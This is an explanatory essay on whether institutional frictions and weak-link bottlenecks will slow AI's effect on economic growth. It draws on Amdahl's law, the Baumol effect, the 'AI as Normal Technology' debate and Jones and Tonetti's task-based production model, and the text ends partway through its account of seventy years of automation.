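# Why Frictions and Bottlenecks May Limit What AI Can Optimise in Societies and Economies

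## What optimisation, friction and bottlenecks mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can already do much of people's work with words, code and mathematics, and they are improving quickly. But economists, AI researchers and forecasters give estimates that differ tenfold or more for how fast this will change economies and institutions. Some expect AI to multiply economic growth within a few years. Others expect its effects to take decades, much as electricity's did, because a new factory, hospital or law needs permits, materials, trained people and agreement as well as good ideas.

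In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) set out a range of views on how fast AI could make the economy grow. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30% and beyond. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, though the phrase doesn't specify how long a doubling would take. They think 4–5% a year is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

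Yet they also call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already under way. This combination of views is common. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance that by 2030 AI would at least be able to finish coding tasks that take a person five days and run research laboratories semi-autonomously. They still forecast American economic growth of about 2.5% a year.

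*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then rapidly outstrips people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, likens AI to electricity or the internet. The two camps set out their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, where Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. They disagree with the *AI 2027* group about the pace of progress and what slows it.

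### What an optimiser needs

To optimise is to choose the actions that score best on a stated objective, given a model of the world. A delivery firm that plans its vans' routes by computer is a simple example. The objective is to drive the fewest miles, the model is a map with travel times, and the possible actions are the orders in which a van might visit its stops. The firm owns the vans and employs the drivers, so the vans will follow whatever route the software picks.

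A person or machine trying to optimise a town's health care needs an objective, knowledge of how the town works, actions that are physically available, and the authority to take them. In a society, few of these are given in advance, and any of them can be lacking, as building a hospital shows.

Surgeons may want more operating theatres, while villages an hour away want an emergency department and the finance ministry wants the lowest cost per patient. A planner can calculate the best hospital design for any of these aims, or any weighting of them, but the calculation does not determine which aim or weighting to choose. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* extends the point to whole economies: even if AI could automate all production, people would still have to decide what to produce, and that decision is a social one. The Bennett School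 of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) criticises economic studies of AI because almost all examine how far it could raise productivity, and few address what the higher productivity would be for.

Even if the town agrees on an objective, the planner needs information to meet it. Ground surveys and population forecasts are on file, but how night nurses move patients when a lift is out of order, or which local contractor finishes on time, is mostly in people's heads. This is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down. Other facts do not exist yet, such as how many patients will prefer the new hospital to the old one. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu about the effects of advanced AI, the innovation economist Matt Clancy pointed out that an AI might have to learn some jobs at the speed of a human apprentice, because the work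 generates data no faster than that.

Available actions are what the planner could do if nobody objected. The best design may call for 400 nurses in a region that has 250 to hire, and training more takes years. Concrete takes weeks to harden fully. A cleverer planner can work around some of these limits, for example with a layout that needs fewer nurses, but must still choose among actions that someone can carry out.

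A project can also be delayed or blocked by people with authority over it. Even with a crane on site and a crew ready, the law may forbid work until the council grants planning permission. The owner of the best plot may refuse to sell, even if an AI has identified it as the ideal location. Clancy's long list of obstacles includes environmental assessments and professional licences as well as planning. The hospital's opponents can use AI too. The Gradient quotes the journalist Callum Williams, who says an objector can use a chatbot to produce a well-written 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which someone then has to answer.

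More intelligence helps with some of these shortages more than others. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes Amodei's comparison with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes. Amodei proposes treating intelligence the same way, as one input among several, and asking how much a task gains from a little more of it and which other inputs become scarce once it is plentiful. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the passage, puts more weight than Amodei does on human imperfections and on existing laws and institutions.

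### Frictions, bottlenecks and ceilings

A friction is anything that adds cost or delay to getting something done, such as a permit, a negotiation or retraining. A bottleneck is a scarce step or input that limits the whole process, however much the other steps improve.

The same permit can be a friction or a bottleneck. Suppose planning permission for the hospital takes six weeks, while the architects spend ten weeks on detailed drawings. The permit is then a friction, because it adds fees and frustration but does not delay the opening. If permission takes two years, it is a bottleneck, because every other trade waits for it and halving the architects' time would not open the hospital any sooner. A step is a bottleneck if speeding up that step alone would bring forward the finish.

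Bottlenecks also move from one part of a process to another. Once the council can decide in a month, the shortage of nurses may set the opening date. Both camps in the Asterisk essay expect the same pattern in AI research. Until AI can do virtually everything that top human experts can, they expect that automating one part of the work will leave another part holding up the rest, so research as a whole will speed up only moderately.

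A limit can be a delay, which postpones an outcome, or a permanent ceiling, which is never passed. Tamay Besiroglu, the AI researcher who debated Clancy, thinks most of the obstacles people name are delays. On this view, if the last few tasks prove hard to automate, growth will jump once they are automated. Before accepting that a scarce material could limit growth permanently, Besiroglu wants evidence that the economy cannot do without it, that even advanced technology offers no substitute, and that great effort could not raise the supply about tenfold. Clancy's case does not depend on any single ceiling. The two disagree about whether a vast number of small delays, in materials, data, regulation and waiting for natural processes, would keep slowing growth as new delays replaced old ones.

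Within the period a forecast covers, a long delay can have the same effect as a ceiling. Moll and Imas decline to argue about the economy of 2080 or 2100, so a twenty-year delay would be enough to make their forecast for the next fifteen years correct.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented an argument about how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. Its usual form is:

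speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that improves, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If the original time is 1, the untouched part still takes 1 − p and the improved part shrinks from p to p/s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new.

A 100-day project might involve 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting, perhaps for a test result or an official's signature. AI speeds up the thinking but not the waiting, so p, the share of the project that AI speeds up, is 0.8.

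| How much faster the thinking gets | Days thinking | Days waiting | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 times | 40 | 20 | 60 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 8 | 20 | 28 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| Infinitely | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

Most of the gain from faster thinking comes early. Once thinking is ten times faster, making it instantaneous saves only 8 more days, while halving the wait instead saves 10 and brings the overall speed-up to 5.6. If the wait stays the same, the speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. Beyond a certain point, the share of the job that AI cannot speed up therefore matters far more than how much faster AI does the rest.

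*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to work that people do with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Agents replace the processors, and the share of a job new enough to need human thought replaces 1 − p. If a fifth of the job is novel in this sense, adding agents can make it at most five times faster.

The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on two things staying fixed, and they may not. One is the size of the job. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more computing power can take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* acknowledges that agents could similarly get through more routine problems in the same time. For example, an office whose projects each involve 20 days of waiting can run fifty of them at once.

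The other is the wait itself, which good thinking may shorten. In Besiroglu's example, rocket engineers who now launch one design, watch it explode and try another the next year could, with enough money, launch tens or hundreds of designs at almost the same time. Clancy found this speculative and asked how much AI could learn from parallel experiments. Much of the wider argument about AI and growth is about how large p is and whether it stays constant.

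### Three terms from economics

A general-purpose technology is used in many industries, has a lot of room for technical improvement, and makes research in those industries more productive, which leads to further inventions. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, give the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer as examples. The benefits can take a long time to arrive because they depend partly on those further inventions. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, dates the electrification of British and American factories and homes to between 1880 and 1950.

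The Baumol effect is the growing share of spending that goes to activities whose productivity rises slowly. William Baumol and William Bowen described the mechanism in the 1960s, using musicians as an example. A Schubert quartet still takes four players the same number of minutes to perform, but their pay has to keep up with wages in trades where output per hour has risen sharply, or they would leave for those trades. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, examined American industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that relative prices rose and relative output fell in the technologically stagnant ones.

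The Gradient gives an AI version in which an economy produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't change construction, the economy may only double in size, because think-pieces are a poor substitute for buildings. Amdahl's formula gives almost the same figure when p is one half. The economy is still richer than before, and Baumol argued that a society with rising productivity can keep affording its stagnant services, even as they take up more of its income and slow its growth.

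Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. The world economy would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30, and a change on the scale of electrification would take seven years instead of seventy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds that output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu used a looser threshold of ten times the past century's average rate, but required that growth to last at least a decade. Clancy calculated that ten years of 20% annual growth in income per person would equal about 90 years of progress at the usual 2%.

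Some very bold forecasts fall well short of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. Anthropic's economic scenarios, as the Bennett School of Public Policy reports them, range from growth of 2.4% a year to 15.4% in the "extreme" case, which is about half that threshold.

### Where the views part

People who doubt that AI will transform economies quickly give different reasons. Some argue that firms, professions and regulators adopt new tools only as fast as they can learn to trust and use them. Others argue that the slowest essential steps in production limit total output, however fast the other steps become. A view that goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek is that no optimiser can gather the knowledge it needs, because that knowledge is scattered among people and some of it arises as they trade. Opponents of all these views argue that sufficiently capable AI would remove bottlenecks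 or find ways around them.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the claims that advanced AI will be slow to spread and that strict speed limits govern AI progress. Researchers can partly test these claims by measuring how quickly people and firms are adopting AI, and how much it can speed up research when computing power and experiments are scarce. The two sides also disagree about whether greater intelligence brings power over people and institutions, and whether some frictions protect those institutions, so that removing them would do harm. Evidence may not bring the two sides together quickly. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) observes that technologists and economists still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to agree, and suggests that the cause may be beliefs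 they held before they considered AI.

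## The view that institutions set the pace of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out this view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI's main effects to take decades, even if AI systems keep improving quickly. They argue that a better system changes little until someone builds a useful product with it and people rearrange their work around that product.

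### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, such as large language models, from innovation, which they define as building products that use those methods. Diffusion follows as people and organisations adopt the products. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, illustrates the sequence with a law firm. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many firms adopt the tool. Even then, a firm has to decide who checks the tool's citations and what to charge for work that used to take a junior lawyer a week.

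Each step has its own speed limit. A laboratory can release a much better model overnight, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on laboratories slowing down. They are most concerned with the limits that come later, when a mistake can hurt someone or when people have to change what they do.

Their evidence on high-stakes uses comes from their earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, which lists about 50 ways in which organisations use software to predict what a person will do and then decide how to treat that person. Courts estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, and welfare agencies estimate whether a child is at risk. Most of these systems use regression, a decades-old statistical method that adds up a few hand-picked facts about the person, weighting each one. Few use more complex methods, and the paper reports none that use transformers, the design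 behind today's language models.

They attribute much of this lag to safety, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it will fail. Epic, which supplies software to hospitals, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so a prescription is an excellent sign of it in old records, but it is useless as a warning on a ward because by then the doctor has spotted the illness.

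The sepsis case gives hospitals a good reason to be careful, but it is weaker evidence that they are, because they were already using the tool when it failed. The survey of 50 uses has a similar weakness. An agency might keep its old regression for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as because it is cheap or because newer methods barely improve predictions about individual people. Regulation is stronger evidence for the view. American regulators supervise medical devices and the European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk systems, so developers in these fields cannot simply release a product and see what happens.

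### Why a capable system can still be hard to use

An AI system may be able to do a task and yet fail too often for anyone to rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap, and self-driving cars are their main example. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game did no harm. Car developers used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data for improving the software. But a crash can kill someone, so developers could make each round only somewhat bigger than the last, and the process took more than two decades.

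More recent evidence comes from *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote to a large machine-learning conference. Suppose an AI agent scores 70% on a test. It might succeed every time on seven tasks out of ten, so a firm can hand it those seven. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, so somebody has to check everything it does. The agent tests that Narayanan's team looked at give the same score in both cases. The team therefore measured consistency separately, along with how well agents cope with small changes in their surroundings, whether they can tell when they have failed, and whether the damage can be undone. Across about 24 months of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

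That result covers only two benchmarks, and a slow trend can speed up. Better models also seem more likely to overcome unreliability than any other barrier on the list, although Narayanan counts it among those that only gradual use in the field will overcome.

Tacit knowledge, such as the unwritten know-how of a hospital or an insurer, is harder for developers to acquire because it is absent from any training data. They may have to repeat the same trial and error in every industry and, for complex work, in each organisation. Privacy rules make it even harder to pool what they learn.

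Some knowledge doesn't exist yet, and getting it means trying things on people. A central bank cannot test different interest rates on copies of the same country to see which works best. New medicines need clinical trials, which, as Narayanan points out, often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. The 2025 essay argues that societies probably will not let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly, and should not.

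Even where no one is at risk, habit slows adoption. The essay cites an August 2024 survey that found 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The historical model for this view is the economist Paul David's study of electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electric generators were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a phrase Narayanan and Kapoor quote. Factory owners who switched to electricity found that it didn't help much.

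The reason was the shape of the building. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Machines stood where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors, and the whole system had to turn even if only one machine was in use. Many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but the work moved through the building as before.

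The large gains came once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the production steps, which made the production line possible. The change also required new buildings, new ways of controlling the work, and workers with more autonomy, whom firms had to hire and train differently. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so firms in many industries had to find it by experiment. An owner whose old factory still worked had good reason to put off rebuilding it.

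A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same meetings, approvals and job descriptions is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old system of belts to drive its machines.

The analogy with electricity is imperfect because factories needed power stations and wires before they could use electricity, whereas AI arrives on computers and phones that people already own, over existing networks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept this in their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They think instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but that it makes adoption feel much faster than it is, because people now have to decide about each new capability as soon as they hear of it. In the past, the price of a computer would have delayed that decision for years.

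The other, more serious omission is that AI can help firms adopt it, whereas an electric motor could not design the factory that would make the best use of it. AI can write the code that connects it to a firm's old database, draft the new procedures and coach the staff. It also fits into existing work more easily than a motor did. The AI Futures Project compares it to a paralegal whom a lawyer can consult without rebuilding the office. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that many of the remaining steps require people to agree. Better plans alone would not modernise American air traffic control, for example. They note in the guide that it still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

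Electrification is therefore good evidence that the big gains come only after reorganisation, but much weaker evidence about how long they will take to arrive. A good part of those 40 years was spent on wiring and construction. An accounting firm adopting AI can skip most of that work, though a hospital or a steelworks can skip less.

### What the authors have since changed

The guide reduces the thesis to the claim that a long causal chain lies between an improvement in AI and its effect on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. Many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor say this holds even under recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. They are less confident in a footnote, where they write that the whole thesis might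 be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives.

By July 2026 that footnote had become part of the main argument. In the keynote, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects the barriers to come down over a couple of decades, even if models stopped improving today, because people would keep integrating existing models, rewriting rules and recording what experts know.

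These statements are hard to reconcile, because if the important limits are outside the AI system, it is unclear why a system that improves itself should be an exception. Narayanan partly answers this in a September 2026 note about Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out. He predicts that automating even 100% of tasks in most cognitive jobs would cause no sudden break, because people would still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. Full recursive self-improvement worries him because it would be a closed loop with too few points at which people could oversee it, and he suggests regulating it directly. His exception is therefore mainly about control, and it leaves open how fast the economy would change if that control were lost.

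Software has become Narayanan and Kapoor's main test case because programmers adopted AI very quickly and faced few regulatory barriers. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they divide the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Writing code had sped up far more than deciding what to build or delivering it.

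A count of releases is a crude measure, since a release can contain more than it used to, but a gap that wide is hard to explain away. The paper's further claim, that better AI alone will never close the gap, needs more evidence than this study provides. The paper argues that the work of deciding never shrinks, because once AI can make a given choice, every competitor can make it too, and people move on to harder choices. On delivery, it points out that today's AI is too unreliable for teams to ship important code they do not understand. That limit on capability could disappear, in which case the paper calls for norms and liability law to keep people accountable. Human checking would then slow delivery because societies had chosen to keep it, and a firm under pressure from competitors might want to drop it.

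They have also narrowed the argument's scope. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, notes that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Delays in hospitals and law firms are therefore no guide to how soon criminals will use AI.

### The boldest adopters

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, responded to the original essay in a piece for the AI Futures Project. He thinks the boldest adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool in the 2010s needed meetings, a contract, IT specialists and training sessions, whereas a doctor who wants to check a treatment plan today can just open ChatGPT. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions,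 and a survey in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He regards the sepsis and reoffending tools as outdated examples from an earlier debate, when AI was not yet general enough for individuals to use without asking their employers.

The *guide* replies that access is different from diffusion, which depends on how much people use a tool and what for. It cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, though often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The figures of 76% and 12% are so far apart that the surveys almost certainly measured different things, and both are now old.

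Alexander is right that individuals can get around a slow institution, and *AI as Normal Technology* gives this too little weight. But a doctor who consults a chatbot still works in the same clinic, with the same number of appointments and the same liability for mistakes. Patients may get better care, though treating twice as many of them would require someone to reorganise the clinic, and reorganisation is what took so long in the factories.

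Alexander's scenario depends most on adoption by AI companies, followed by governments and armed forces, and doesn't need clinics to change quickly. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so the usual reasons for slow adoption hardly apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that faster research inside an AI company's laboratory still runs into obstacles outside it. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

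Alexander also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, and some drive passably after 10 or 20 hours, so learning to drive does not have to take decades. Self-driving cars took much longer because current AI learns far less from each example than people do, and he sees no reason why that should last. The 2025 essay had anticipated a similar argument and warned that there may be no single breakthrough that makes AI learn efficiently in every setting.

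Alexander's point about learning is strong, but developers also have to show that the car is safe. If human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, close to the American figure, a fleet would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it does better. (At the human rate, the chance of getting through 300 million miles without one is e⁻³, or about 5%.) Better learning does not reduce the miles required, but simulations and data on minor crashes can, if regulators and the public accept them as proof.

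### Whether electricity is the right comparison

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique posted in May 2026, proposes comparing AI with social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread within years. It adds that the slowness of institutions is evidence only about institutions, not about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that point, since they are trying to predict the pace of institutions. The critique concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It mainly objects to the word "normal", because a slow change could still be unlike any before it.

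Others think the comparison with earlier technologies fails once AI is good enough. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a common view among people who work on AI safety that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after arriving, whereas electricity took decades. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can come to do everything people can, including managing other AIs. If it can, the people whose habits and skills slow adoption would no longer be needed for the work.

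That would remove some of the barriers. A firm made up of AI systems has no staff to retrain, but it still needs a licence to practise medicine, patients for its trials, and customers willing to deal with it. theahura's formula leaves out the time these requirements would add, which is a separate question from how capable the AI is.

### Whether the thesis can be proved wrong

Critics also complain that no evidence could count against the thesis. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by construction, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. It also argues that if the failure of past predictions of a sharp break is a reason to dismiss new ones, then no change could ever be bigger than the ones before it.

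Some of the authors' own remarks encourage the complaint. They call the thesis "almost tautological" in the *guide*, and say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. They also decline to describe what 2035 or 2045 will look like. They say they are offering a worldview meant to show where people can still intervene, and that a detailed scenario would hide how much depends on what people choose. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

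The complaint is fair about the framework, because a long chain from invention to impact is compatible with any speed when each link might take a decade or a week. But a few years of explosive growth would refute the forecast of decades, as would a large regulated industry doubling its output soon after a new model came out, with its laws and organisation unchanged. The claim about people with AI can also be tested one field at a time, by checking whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. In chess they no longer do, as the authors accept.

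According to a commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said in an interview that he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. That period is almost over, and whether today's agents qualify is debatable.

Slow change so far does little to settle the matter, because both sides predicted that the economy would still look fairly ordinary in 2026. Alexander's group wrote in 2025 that it expected self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years, and it expects major economic changes to follow.

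## The view that the slowest steps limit total output

Output might grow slowly even if every hospital, law firm and factory adopted AI the week it came out, because production also needs work that AI does not speed up. Economists call such a task a weak link, meaning that production can't do without it and doing more of something else doesn't make up for it. This argument is about how the parts of production depend on each other, so it could be right even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about slow institutions.

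The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, have developed this view furthest, with a model of the American economy fitted to more than 70 years of data. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a version for general readers. He points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to do the slower steps, such as deciding which matrix the computer should invert. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks these slow steps, or "weak links", are the main reason economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do.

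### From a faulty seal to a theory of growth

The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 O-ring theory of production after the rubber seals in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened the seals. In Kremer's model, a product takes many steps to make and a mistake at any step can spoil it, so the chance of a sound product is the chance of success at each step multiplied together. If twenty workers each succeed 99% of the time, 82% of the products are sound. If each succeeds 95% of the time, only 36% are. Small differences in skill at every step therefore produce large differences in output, which helps to explain why some countries are so much richer than others.

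*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) credits Kremer with the first formal model of weak links, and Charles Jones (2011) and Garett Jones (2013) with extending it. Charles Jones, who later worked with Tonetti, was also trying to explain poverty. An unreliable electricity supply hurts every firm that uses power, including the builders and banks that the power company needs in order to expand.

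These models were about the damage that a bad link does. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI, asking how much an economy gains when some links improve greatly and the rest stay the same. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary of that work, bottlenecks may hold growth down, but growth could explode if AI took over all the work of producing both goods and ideas. The work did not measure how much the bottlenecks limit growth.

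### The production function

Jones and Tonetti start from a formula that economists have long used to combine many inputs into one output. Leaving out a multiplier for general productivity, it is:

Y = (Σ αᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

Y is total output, and Yᵢ is the amount of task i done. The weight αᵢ reflects how important the task is. Σ means summing over all tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can use more of one task to make up for less of another. If a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, firms use roughly σ times 10% more of it. When σ is 0.3, they use only about 3% more, so they spend less on it than before.

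With σ below 1, the power (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term shrinks towards zero as the task becomes abundant, and the scarce tasks dominate the sum. At σ = 1/2 the power is −1, so Y = 1/(Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ). If two tasks are equally important, a hundredfold increase in one almost doubles output, and no increase in that task alone could more than double it, as in The Gradient's example of think-pieces and buildings. This is Amdahl's law again, with the weights in place of shares of time. At σ = 1 or above, an infinite amount of any one task would make total output infinite.

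In this model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, but people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task. A farmer can till soil by hand, with an ox or with a tractor steered by satellite, and will choose whichever is cheapest. Automation happens when a firm switches a task from people to machines because machines have become cheaper.

### What infinite productivity would add

The formula allows a simple calculation of what an economy would gain if AI made some of its tasks infinitely productive. Let X be the output of those tasks and R the output of the rest, with weights a and b, and write r for the negative power (σ−1)/σ. Then:

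Y^r = a·X^r + b·R^r

As X grows without limit, X^r goes to zero, and the new level of output is b^(1/r)·R. The weight b is hard to observe, but spending is not. In competitive markets, the remaining tasks' share of spending equals their share of the sum on the right. If the tasks that AI takes over account for a share s of the economy today, the others account for 1 − s, which equals b·R^r / Y^r. Dividing new output by old and substituting gives:

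gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 1/2, the power is 1 and the gain is 1/(1−s), which is Amdahl's limit with s in place of p. When s is small, the percentage gain is about s × σ/(1−σ).

Jones and Tonetti work through three cases. The first is software, which makes up about 2% of American gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. The second is cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. It makes up about a third of GDP, on their assumption that it earns half of all labour income. In the third and most extreme case, machines do 95% of all tasks with infinite productivity. The table shows the factor by which output would multiply in each case.

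| σ | Software (s = 2%) | All cognitive work (s = 1/3) | 95% of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

Free and unlimited software would therefore make the country about 2% richer at σ = 1/2. Their preferred value of σ is 0.3, at which infinitely productive cognitive work adds 19%. Their March 2026 draft gives 18%, but the formula gives 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, also gives 19%.

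The software result is less surprising given what the calculation leaves out. The 2% covers only the industry that publishes software, and the code that banks and carmakers write for themselves is counted in other industries. Even so, doubling the share would still give a small number. A bigger omission is that the calculation holds everything else fixed, although better software can help automate tasks outside software.

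Although 19% is far from infinite, it would be a large gain. The formula gives its size but not its timing. If the gain arrived over ten years, it would add about 1.75 percentage points to growth each year, nearly doubling the usual rise in American income per person. Over thirty years, it would add about 0.6 points a year.

Holding everything else fixed also means that R, the output of the remaining tasks, does not change, so the calculation assumes that the accountants and programmers whose work AI takes over produce nothing afterwards. If they moved to the remaining tasks and produced as much there, R would rise by half and total output by about 78% instead of 19%. The 78% figure is too high, since an accountant would need years to become an electrician, as well as tools and customers. For the first few years after such a change, 19% is the better estimate, but over a generation it is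 probably too low.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti then use the model to work out how much past growth came from automation. They use government statistics for the whole American private business sector from 1950 to 2023, for farming from 1950 to 2021, and for the computer, motor vehicle, retail and software industries from 1987 to 2017. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain, was 1.2% a year in the private business sector.

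Switching a task to a machine produces no gain at the moment of the switch. A firm buys a welding robot when the robot becomes as cheap as a welder, so on the first day it saves nothing. The gain comes later, because robots go on getting better and cheaper while a welder with a torch improves very little. In the model, productivity growth is therefore:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

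The baseline is what the economy would gain from people improving at their tasks and from any other source of productivity. Statisticians do not record how fast machines and people improve at individual tasks, so Jones and Tonetti infer these rates from how quickly machines took over tasks and from an assumption about which tasks they took over first.

Jones and Tonetti assume that firms, on average, automate the tasks with higher than average labour costs. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as difficult sums, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. If so, machines first take over the tasks at which people are least productive, and those tasks use a lot of labour. They suggest that future researchers could test this.

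To measure how quickly machines took over tasks, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, after considering hiring research assistants to study each industry's history. The tool listed at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimated how far each had been automated at roughly ten-year intervals. Jones and Tonetti then averaged the estimates. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with machines taking over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing each year.

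From these figures, Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, whose own rate of improvement was −0.1% a year or less. Capital earned 35% of income on average, so the faster improvement of machines accounts for essentially all of the 1.2% (0.35 × 3.6 = 1.26). The rate for people excludes gains from better schooling, which the official statistics count separately, and from better tools. Jones and Tonetti guess that, without a computer, today's graduate would not be much better than one from 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices.

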